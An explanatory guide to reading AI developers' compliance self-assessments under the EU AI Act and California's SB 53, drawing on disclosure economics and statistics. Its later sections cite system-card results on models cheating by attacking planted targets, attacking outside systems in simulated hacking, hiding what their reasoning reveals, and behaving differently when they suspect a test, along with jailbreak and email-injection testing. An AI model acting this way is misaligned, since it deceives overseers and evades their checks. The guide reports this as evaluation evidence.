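# How to read AI developers' self-assessments of compliance critically

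## What a self-assessment is and where the law relies on it

A self-assessment is a document in which an AI developer reports its own judgement of whether its system meets a legal or voluntary requirement. Developers often have to make this judgement and publish or file the result. They write self-assessments under the European Union's AI Act, a Californian law on the most capable models, and commitments that no law required. Regulators, customers, journalists and researchers read them, mostly without access to the system, the test data or the people who ran the tests.

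A self-assessment might include this sentence: "We evaluated our CV-screening system on 5,000 past applications, and it meets the accuracy requirement of the AI Act." The claim is the statement that could be true or false, here that the system meets the requirement. The criterion is the rule or threshold for judging the claim, here the Act's accuracy requirement. The evidence is whatever bears on whether the claim is true, here the test on 5,000 applications. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so someone had to choose one before the claim could be true or false, and in this case the developer did. The sentence also gives the size of the test but not its result.

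The same statement would carry different weight if someone else signed it. In a self-assessment, the developer gathers the evidence and signs the result, while the criterion may come from a legislature, a standards body or the developer itself. In an audit, the company usually still writes the report, but an outside auditor tests it, normally against a published standard, and signs an opinion on it. In a certification, an outside body examines a product or management system against a standard and signs a certificate. Under EU product law, the organisations that may do this for regulated products are called notified bodies; most are private, and a national authority designates them. In a regulator's inspection, the criterion comes from the law, and officials choose what to examine and can compel the company to cooperate. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules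 on general-purpose AI models, also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, the amended Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database) allows the Office to enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff and order access to the system itself.

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and places it on the market. The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems are products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Others are intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. For Annex III uses, the provider's first self-assessment is deciding whether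 its system is high-risk, and this comes before all the other duties.

The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to rely on at least one of four conditions:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
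- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Software that converts CVs into a common format might therefore qualify, but software that scores applicants on their personal traits would not. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines as the purpose "as specified by the provider". The provider thus both describes the system and judges whether it qualifies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities if they ask.

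EU bodies disagreed until mid-2026 about how much of this outsiders would see. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration duty for systems that providers had classed as not high-risk. The EU's two data-protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Parliament and Council restored the duty, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but reduced what providers must enter. The final text no longer requires the list of member states where the system is on sale or "a short summary of the grounds" for treating it as not high-risk, a phrase from the older wording preserved in Statewatch's *Annex II*. The list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page still includes the system's name, purpose and status, and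 the condition in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies. The public will therefore see that the provider claims the system is not high-risk and which condition it relies on, but the reasoning stays in the provider's files until a national authority asks for it. An authority that sees only the name of a condition has little basis for deciding which files to request.

### Internal control and the declaration of conformity

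Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for demonstrating whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which procedure applies to which system. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement, the provider must use "internal control", an assessment done without a notified body (an outside assessor). For biometric systems, such as remote identification by face, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine its quality management and technical documentation. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which sometimes requires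 an outside body and sometimes gives the manufacturer a choice.

*Annex VI* sets out internal control as three checks by the provider. The provider first verifies that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures and responsibilities for design, testing and data, complies with Article 17 of the Act. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Last, it verifies that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

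All the evidence in this procedure comes from the provider. Annex VI does not require a new test of the system, though the documentation should report earlier ones. Article 11 of the Act requires the provider to write that documentation "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance, so in the second step the provider examines a file that it wrote to support a favourable answer. The process is still useful, because someone who has to show compliance requirement by requirement will often find a gap while writing, and a regulator who opens the file later has specific claims to test. But when a company reports having "completed the conformity assessment" under Annex VI, it means that the company reviewed its own documents, not that anyone else examined the system.

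The assessment also covers the system only as it was on a particular date. According to the German engineering association VDE, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. If the provider keeps updating the system, it is worth comparing the assessed version with the one on sale.

At the end, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 47* text, the provider must draw one up for each high-risk system and keep it available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The declaration states that the system meets the Act's requirements and, under the Annex V text hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. It therefore contains a claim, a criterion and a signature, but almost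 no evidence. It was not designed to provide evidence, but it establishes who is responsible if the claim turns out to be false.

### Documents for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and their providers have separate duties under the Act. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The form for this summary is the first public one that the Act has produced. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is classed as having systemic risk. This class covers the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models also to evaluate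 them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers may sign the Code and rely on it to show that they comply, or show this by other means. Companies may overstate what signing proves, since the lawmakers noted in the 2026 amendment that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signatories fill in a standard Model Documentation Form covering, among other things, the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signatories must keep the form for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request.

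Providers of models with systemic risk owe two further documents under the Code. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, is the Code's version of what the industry calls a safety framework, a standing document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* text, the signatory must describe and justify its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. It must attach a changelog to every update, explaining how and why the Framework changed. At least once a year, it must also assess whether it has kept to the Framework and explain any lapse, which is plainly a self-assessment of compliance. The second document, the Model Report, covers a single model and tells the AI Office which risks the signatory identified, how it analysed and reduced them, and what part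 outside evaluators played.

Under the Code, the provider writes much of the criterion, gathers the evidence and signs the assessment, whereas the legislature wrote the criterion for internal control, however vaguely. There is a fair reason for this, since the Code acknowledges that methods for judging the safety of such models are still developing, and a threshold fixed in law in 2025 might have been useless a year later. But a provider can truthfully say "we complied with our Framework" whether that Framework is demanding or lax.

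Outsiders can see rather little of all this:

| Document | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment that a system is not high-risk | National authorities, on request | A database entry naming the condition, without the reasons |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Authorities, on request; a notified body if one takes part | Not the file; the database has a short description and usually the instructions for use |
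| Declaration of conformity | National authorities, on request | A copy in the database |
| Model Documentation Form | AI Office, on request; relevant parts to companies building on the model | Nothing, unless the provider publishes it |
| Training-data summary | Everyone | All of it |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office, unredacted | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
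| Model Report | AI Office | A summary on the same condition, with an exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than others |

Under Article 49, database entries for police, migration and border-control systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. For self-classified systems, those entries do not even include the condition the provider relied on. Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally instead of in the database.

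### What applies now and what comes later

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

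The duties for high-risk systems were originally due on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The regulation postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the articles on conformity assessment, declarations and registration are in the fifth. Those articles still appear to have nothing to apply to until the first section takes effect, because it contains the rule that makes a system high-risk. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities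 must comply by 2 August 2030. A system may therefore lawfully lack a declaration in 2028.

As of December 2026, the Act does not yet require any provider to draw up a declaration of conformity. A company that presents one is acting early, perhaps to prepare or to impress customers. Nearly all the evidence of how self-assessment under the Act works in practice comes from a few large companies that provide general-purpose models and have unusually big safety and legal teams. That evidence may be a poor guide to what a small maker of recruitment software will write in 2028.

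### System cards and California's SB 53

Many of the most detailed self-assessments originated outside EU law. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers started publishing system cards voluntarily and still choose most of the contents. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of this practice compulsory. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators, which they may include in a system card. They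 may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Here too the developer writes its own criterion, but it must publish it, whereas the fullest documents under the EU Code go to the AI Office and may remain unpublished.

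### Why lawmakers rely on it

The best argument for self-assessment is that the developer knows more. It has the training data, the internal test logs, the early versions that failed and the engineers who remember why. An outsider who arrives a week before release cannot reconstruct that history. The Code's drafters made this point about serious incidents, arguing that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company learns of the harm, so somebody inside has to record it beforehand.

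Speed and cost also favour self-assessment. A provider can assess a new version as it builds it, without waiting for a notified body, and the delays behind the new timetable suggest how long it takes to set up standards and authorities. Regulators also have few staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Even a staff of that size could not repeat every developer's tests. The experts had written the chapter for an expected 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that within a few years hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold.

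However, the developer gains from a favourable answer, most of all at classification, where a finding of "not high-risk" removes nearly all the duties that would otherwise follow. Inside knowledge of the system is also a risk, because the developer can leave out anything that only it knows. Even an honest developer can miss problems, since people who have spent a year building a system are badly placed to notice what they never thought to test. Using outside assessors does not remove the conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

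As a compromise, the EU lets providers assess their own compliance but holds them accountable afterwards. A provider must keep the documents for years, and authorities can demand them. For systems the AI Office supervises, the provider can also be fined for giving incorrect or misleading replies to the Office's requests. Providers therefore have good reason to be accurate to the extent that they expect an authority to ask.

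## What makes a statement informative and not merely persuasive

Readers who cannot demand a developer's files have only the text of its self-assessment. They can still ask whether a developer that fell short of the requirement would have been less likely to write each sentence.

Here, a statement is informative if compliant developers make it more often than non-compliant ones. The bigger the gap between the two rates, the more a reader learns from the statement. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) presents a general version of this idea, in which a signal is neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth, and good news if it becomes more likely as the truth gets better. For example, a week without a failure is good news about a machine whose failure rate is unknown, because reliable machines have more such weeks. It isn't proof, since an unreliable machine can also go a week without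 failing.

A true statement can be uninformative. "We care deeply about safety" may be true of every developer, in which case it doesn't help readers tell which ones comply.

A statement can be informative whether or not its author meant to persuade. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a firm's officers presenting a new share offering with an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by investment bankers and a demonstration of the firm's technology. They presumably chose every item to help sell the shares. The audited statement is still informative, because a firm in poor shape would have had trouble producing the same one. A self-assessment can likewise be polished and one-sided in tone but full of good evidence. An engineer who isn't trying to persuade anyone can also write "we tested the system thoroughly", which gives the reader almost no information.

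### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose 100 developers publish self-assessments against the same requirement, and 60 of them comply (all figures here are invented). Before reading an assessment, a reader should put the chance that its developer complies at 60%. Now suppose 95% of the compliant developers and 90% of the others write "We red-teamed extensively", meaning that they had people attack the system to find its weaknesses. That makes 57 compliant developers and 36 non-compliant ones, so the chance that a developer who writes the sentence complies is 57 out of 93, or about 61%. The reader has learned almost nothing about compliance, even if all 93 developers told the truth.

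Some developers are more specific. They name the test, give a pass mark that they set beforehand, and report that an outside group repeated the test and got the same result. Suppose 50% of the 60 compliant developers report all of this, and 5% of the 40 others do. That makes 30 compliant developers and 2 non-compliant ones, so a developer that reports it has about a 94% chance of being compliant.

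Bayes' rule is the general form of this counting. With C for compliance, N for non-compliance and S for the statement:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | N) × P(N)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of compliance start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The reader multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of compliant developers who make the statement divided by the share of noncompliant developers who make it. For the red-teaming sentence, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. For the replicated test, it is 50/5, or 10, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 15.

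| What the document contains | Compliant developers (of 60) | Non-compliant developers (of 40) | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We red-teamed extensively" | 57 | 36 | 61% |
| No such sentence | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Replicated test with a pass mark fixed beforehand | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| No such test | 30 | 38 | 44% |

What a developer leaves out is also evidence. If it does not report the replicated test, the chance that it complies falls from 60% to 44%. The drop is modest because half of the compliant developers do not report such a test either. Leaving out the stock sentence about red-teaming lowers the chance about as much, but only 7 developers in 100 leave it out, so a reader can seldom use this evidence.

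The result also depends on the starting estimate of how many developers comply. If only 20 of the 100 developers complied, the same replicated test would bring the probability to about 71%, not 94%. Two readers who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the developer if their starting estimates differ.

A longer statement adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten stock sentences, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together raise a reader's confidence that the developer complies from 60% to about 72% if each were independent evidence. But stock sentences tend to come from the same template, so a developer that writes one will probably write the other nine whether or not it complies.

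Readers will rarely have percentages like these, but it still helps to imagine how a non-compliant developer might have come to write the sentence. If the developer could easily have done so without lying, the ratio is close to 1.

### Why silence can reveal bad news

In the example, half of the compliant developers say nothing about a test that would have helped them. Two papers from 1981 give reasons why this should not happen under certain conditions. One is Milgrom's, and the other is Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Economists call the argument "unravelling". Applied to a developer with a test result, its premises are these:

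1. The developer knows the result, and readers know that it does.
2. Publishing the result costs nothing, and neither does verifying it.
3. The developer may stay silent or be vague, but it cannot lie.
4. It wants readers to think as well of its system as possible, and readers know this.
5. Readers draw the right conclusion from whatever is missing.

Grossman illustrates the reasoning with a seller of apples. Buyers know that a box can hold from zero to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label gives no number, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the seller writes "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

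The same thing happens step by step with test results. Suppose four developers score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and none of them publishes its score. Readers assume each scored the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing, so they do. Readers now know that only lower scores remain hidden and assume 40, so the developer with 50 publishes too. Readers can then work out that the last developer scored 30.

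Milgrom's proof assumes that readers' estimates are right on average, so readers cannot overrate some developers without underrating others. But no developer will stay underrated, because it can always publish its exact result instead. Therefore no developer is overrated either, and readers estimate every developer correctly.

The argument is stronger than it may look because Grossman deliberately chose a hard case. His seller has no competitors and will never meet the buyer again, so neither competition nor reputation gives the seller a reason to be open. The argument also covers vague wording. Milgrom notes that when a salesman says a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it does not exceed it by much. Likewise, "accuracy above 80%" in a self-assessment probably means about 81%, not 95%.

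If all five premises held, a law against lying would be enough, and the law would not need to make developers disclose anything. The case for compulsory disclosure therefore depends partly on how far the premises are from true.

### When silence says less

Publishing often has drawbacks. Suppose that for each of the four developers, they are as bad as losing 15 points. Those with 90 and 70 still gain by publishing. The one with 50 would rise only from 40 to 50, too little to make up for the drawbacks, so it stays silent, as does the one with 30. Silence still suggests a low score, but no longer necessarily the lowest. AI developers have some legitimate reasons not to publish. A detailed account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons could help someone build one, and a published set of test questions may end up in the next model's training data and spoil the test.

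Explaining a result can also take a long time. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers but would need to give a patient years of medical training to explain how. The doctor may be tempted to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" instead, which is quick but hard to verify, partly because nobody knows what "best" means. Some of the empty phrases in self-assessments may arise in a similar way, when a developer has real evidence but someone replaces it with a sentence that a general reader can follow.

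The argument also weakens if readers do not know whether the evidence exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none. Suppose there are four more developers whose systems would also score 90, 70, 50 and 30, but who never ran the test. The tested developers with 90 and 70 publish. The silent group now consists of all four untested developers and the tested ones with 50 and 30, and its average is about 53. The tested developer with 50 is therefore better off staying silent, and the one with 30 gains even more.

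Milgrom pointed to this gap in his own model, which assumes that a buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can sometimes close part of the gap. If a developer reported a test for its last three models but not for the fourth, it almost certainly still knows how to run the test, so it is less likely to have no result. The same goes for a test that a law or code requires. But a developer that expects a bad result may choose not to run the test.

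The premise about readers is the easiest to test in a laboratory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which one player could disclose private information to another, who then acted on what they received. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

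The experiment was a laboratory game, and a professional such as a regulator reading a safety report may do better, but the lack of feedback is still worrying. Someone who buys apples can open the box and check them, but someone who reads a self-assessment may never learn what the missing result was, and so gets little practice in interpreting gaps. A VoxEU column about the experiment concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence. A standard form could do this for AI documents, since readers would notice a blank field more easily than a missing paragraph.

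In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. The buyer's best response is to assume that every unreported item is no better than the worst reported one. It is reasonable to apply the same rule when a developer publishes only some of its test results.

### Cheap talk

Unravelling assumes that nobody can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) sorts most theories of direct communication into two groups. In the first, people can withhold information but not lie. In the second, usually called cheap talk, they can send any message at no cost. The classic study of cheap talk, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), found that a better-informed sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

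Suppose a developer knows how reliable its system is on a scale from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely. A customer wants to rely on the system exactly as much as its reliability warrants, but the developer wants the customer to rely on it 10 points more than that. Exact figures would not stay credible, because a developer whose system is at 50 would report 60, the customer would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then report 70. Two vague words can still be informative. Let "limited" mean anything below 30 and "strong" anything above it, so that the customer assumes the midpoints, 15 and 65. A developer whose system is at 20 would like the customer to assume 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "limited". The dividing line is at 30 because a developer whose system is exactly there would like the customer to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and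 65.

The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the customer can learn from what the developer says. If the developer wanted 25 points more than the system deserved, the dividing line would fall to zero, and the customer would learn nothing from the developer's statement. Compliance claims are often closer to this extreme, because a developer may want to be judged compliant whether or not it complies, and if saying "we comply" had no downside, every developer would say it.

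Penalties can make compliance statements somewhat more informative. A false declaration under the AI Act, or a false statement about a safety framework in California, can be expensive, so a developer takes some risk in saying "we comply with our framework". But penalties only deter statements that someone could show to be false. Words like "robust", "extensive" and "industry-leading" carry little risk under almost any law, and a careful lawyer may prefer them for that reason.

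### True evidence that the developer designed

A developer that decides how the test works can also persuade without lying, hiding anything or being vague. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and must report the full outcome of the investigation, but chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

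With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the 30 guilty defendants out of 100. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, but still cannot do better with the evidence available. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, because following it produces 70 correct verdicts (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as acquitting everyone.

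The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 developers comply. Suppose customers buy only if compliance is at least 75% likely. With a perfect test, 60 developers make a sale. But if the developers, before they know which of their systems comply, choose an easier test that every compliant system and half of the others pass, then 80 systems pass. Of these, 60 are compliant, exactly 75%, so all 80 developers make a sale. Passing is informative by the definition above, with a likelihood ratio of 2. The evidence is true and complete, but the developers chose the test to increase their sales.

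To judge what a pass shows, the reader needs to know how often a non-compliant system would also pass, and a report may well leave this out. In the theory, the prosecutor's best design makes a result in the defendant's favour conclusive, but a result against the defendant only just strong enough to convict. If a safety test is lopsided in the same way, so that a fail would be damning but a pass means little, somebody may have designed it to be passed.

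Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot conceal the result. They give medical trials as a case where this is roughly true, because major journals will consider a trial only if researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients. A developer that announces its test and pass mark in advance comes closer to meeting this assumption, because a bad result is then harder to hide, but it can still choose an easy test. In the first example, the 5% share of non-compliant developers reporting a replicated test is therefore plausible only if the test is hard for a non-compliant system to pass.

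### When other developers copy the signal

These percentages describe developers at one moment. If customers start to prefer developers that report a replicated test, non-compliant developers will have a reason to report one too. If their rate rises from 5% to 25% while the compliant rate stays at 50%, seeing a reported test raises a reader's estimate that the developer is compliant from 60% to only 75%. If their rate reaches 50%, the report doesn't change the estimate at all. "We red-teamed extensively" may have become less informative in the same way. When few companies did any red-teaming, the sentence could plausibly have distinguished the careful ones, but now any company can include it.

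How far imitation goes depends largely on how hard or risky it is for the imitator. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, as Kamenica and Gentzkow summarise it, more able people find it easier to signal a high level of education. Such a signal can last because the people it would flatter most find it too hard to send. Naming a test takes almost no effort for any developer. Announcing a pass mark in advance is riskier for a developer that expects to miss it, and inviting outsiders to repeat the test is riskier for one whose result will not hold up. Imitators will therefore tend to copy the easy parts first, and a reader should expect to see more named tests and more talk of "independent" review before more real replications.

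Grossman describes another way to make a claim expensive for sellers whose product does not live up to it. The quality of a car's construction is hard to describe or verify, but breakdowns are easy to see, so the seller can offer a warranty against them. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay customers €1,000 each time its system made a specified kind of error. The promise would cost €2,000 a year for a system that makes two such errors a year, and €40,000 for one that makes forty. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. An AI system's errors also depend on how the customer uses it, so a good developer may have sound reasons not to make such a promise.

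A signal can remain useful even when noncompliant developers imitate it. Compliant developers may also take up the practice, and its absence then becomes the more informative sign. Suppose 60% of developers are compliant, and 95% of them and 50% of the others report a replicated test. Reporting one raises the probability that a developer is compliant to only 74%, while failing to report one lowers it to 13%. Similarly, when a law requires everyone to have a document, lacking it is much more informative than having it.

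Copying can also lead more developers to comply. A developer that commissions a serious test only to keep up with its competitors may find a fault and fix it. If 10 of the 40 non-compliant developers did so, 70 of the 100 would comply before anyone read their self-assessments.

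## Numbers that cannot be checked

Many figures in self-assessments come from tests that no outsider can repeat, so a number is often no harder to fake than a phrase like "we red-teamed extensively".

A claim is checkable if one can say what someone would have to see or do to find it false. Who could do this varies, and it helps to sort numbers into four grades:

- open: anyone can repeat the measurement, because the test and the model are both available;
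- restricted: someone to whom the developer gives access can repeat it;
- internal: only the developer can repeat it, because the test, the data or the model version never leaves the company;
- undefined: nobody can repeat it, because the developer has not explained what the quantity is.

Suppose a developer describes a chatbot that answers medical questions. A score on a public set of questions is open, and a score on a hospital's private set is restricted. An error rate on the company's own stored conversations is internal. "40% safer than our last model" is undefined unless the developer explains what it counted. Superlatives are often undefined too. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned", where "aligned" roughly means doing what people intend. That implies a ranking of all models, but there is no agreed unit for ranking them.

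An uncheckable number may well be true and carefully measured, but a careless or dishonest developer could have published the same number at little risk. A confidential number is different because there is a definite result and a reason for not publishing it. To tell these cases apart, it helps to imagine an inspector who can open every file and question every engineer. The inspector would find a different number if the published one is false, could confirm the number if it is confidential, and would not know what to look for if it is undefined.

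### What a number needs

"The model failed 2% of our safety tests" is a precise sentence, but nobody could test it without knowing:

- the thing counted (what makes a response a failure?);
- the denominator (2% of how many tests?);
- the sampling (who chose the tests, and were they typical or deliberately hard?);
- the model version, and which safeguards were active;
- the grader (a person, a program or another AI model, and how often does it err?);
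- the threshold (what percentage would have been too high, and when did the developer decide this?);
- the uncertainty (how much would the figure move if the developer ran the tests again?).

Some results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) change a great deal depending on which test problems are used and what safeguards are in place. OpenAI published the card in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because the model may have seen such flaws in training. On an in-house version limited to flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, it succeeded 31.5% of the time, although the two scores may not be calculated in quite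 the same way. In simulated office work, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol caused unwanted outcomes in 18.8% of cases, but in only 8.0% when it was given instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

A reader can sometimes partly reconstruct a missing detail. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, and that this is below its threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The text does not give the threshold, but 78.05% of 41 is 32 bugs, so the threshold must be between 33 and 41. With so few bugs, chance alone could move the score by about ten points in either direction, so it would help to know whether Astra fell short by one bug or by nine.

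### What a zero shows

"We observed no failures" sounds like the best possible result, but it depends almost entirely on the denominator. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

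Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be up to about 1%. With no failures in 30 trials, the rate could be up to about 10%.

OpenAI reports no failures in several tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. They showed no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks with misleading hints, but at 95% confidence the true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 2%. They also passed all 17 tests in which someone explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 16% at the same confidence level.

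The trials also have to be independent. In another test, OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious emails and none succeeded. If each email counts as a trial, the success rate is at most about 1 in 5,500. But the emails arrived in 100 runs of 166 each. If the attacks in a run tend to succeed or fail together, there were in effect only 100 trials, and the upper limit on the success rate could be as high as 3%.

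Developers sometimes report a rate without the number of runs behind it. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task, to see whether the model would cheat by attacking that instead. Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did 55.4% of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, but it reports that Astra solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time, which requires at least 75 runs. With no cheating in that many runs, Astra's true rate of cheating is probably below 4%. Even if there were only 75 runs, the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is clear.

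The rule of three applies only to trials like those in the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results OpenAI includes in the card, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, so its behaviour in real settings may differ. Nobody could have predicted the 12% from the zero on the planted target. OpenAI cautions that the zero provides "limited evidence about other tasks".

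### Hours of testing

Developers often report how much they tested rather than what they found. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) used 200,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, and says this is a partial count. The figure measures effort, and a developer could spend as many hours attacking a model with weak safeguards.

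Effort becomes informative when the developer also reports a result. For example, if the search had found nothing in 200,000 GPU-hours, the rule of three would put the rate of success at no more than about one jailbreak per 67,000 hours. OpenAI reports that its searches did find additional jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop attacks, and that it then added countermeasures. The text does not include the number of jailbreaks or how long each one took to find. A reader could learn much more about the safeguards from those two figures than from the hours.

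A low figure for testing effort can be more useful than a high one, because it limits what readers can conclude from a good result. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had three days with Astra and found little misbehaviour. It concluded that this was not substantial evidence about the model either way, because the time was short and Astra's reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test.

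### Five claims from the GPT-6 Astra system card

| Claim | Grade | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers for clinicians | Open | Someone runs the same questions and gets a clearly different score |
| Astra can control what its written reasoning reveals far better than GPT-5.6 Sol can | Restricted | A tester who sees the full reasoning finds no such gap |
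| Astra is above the threshold for "High" biological capability on three of four tests | Restricted or internal, depending on the test | A version of Astra that never refuses scores below the threshold on one of the three |
| Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol | Internal | People who label the actions without knowing which model took them find similar rates |
| OpenAI will not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" | Undefined | Nothing, until OpenAI states the limit |

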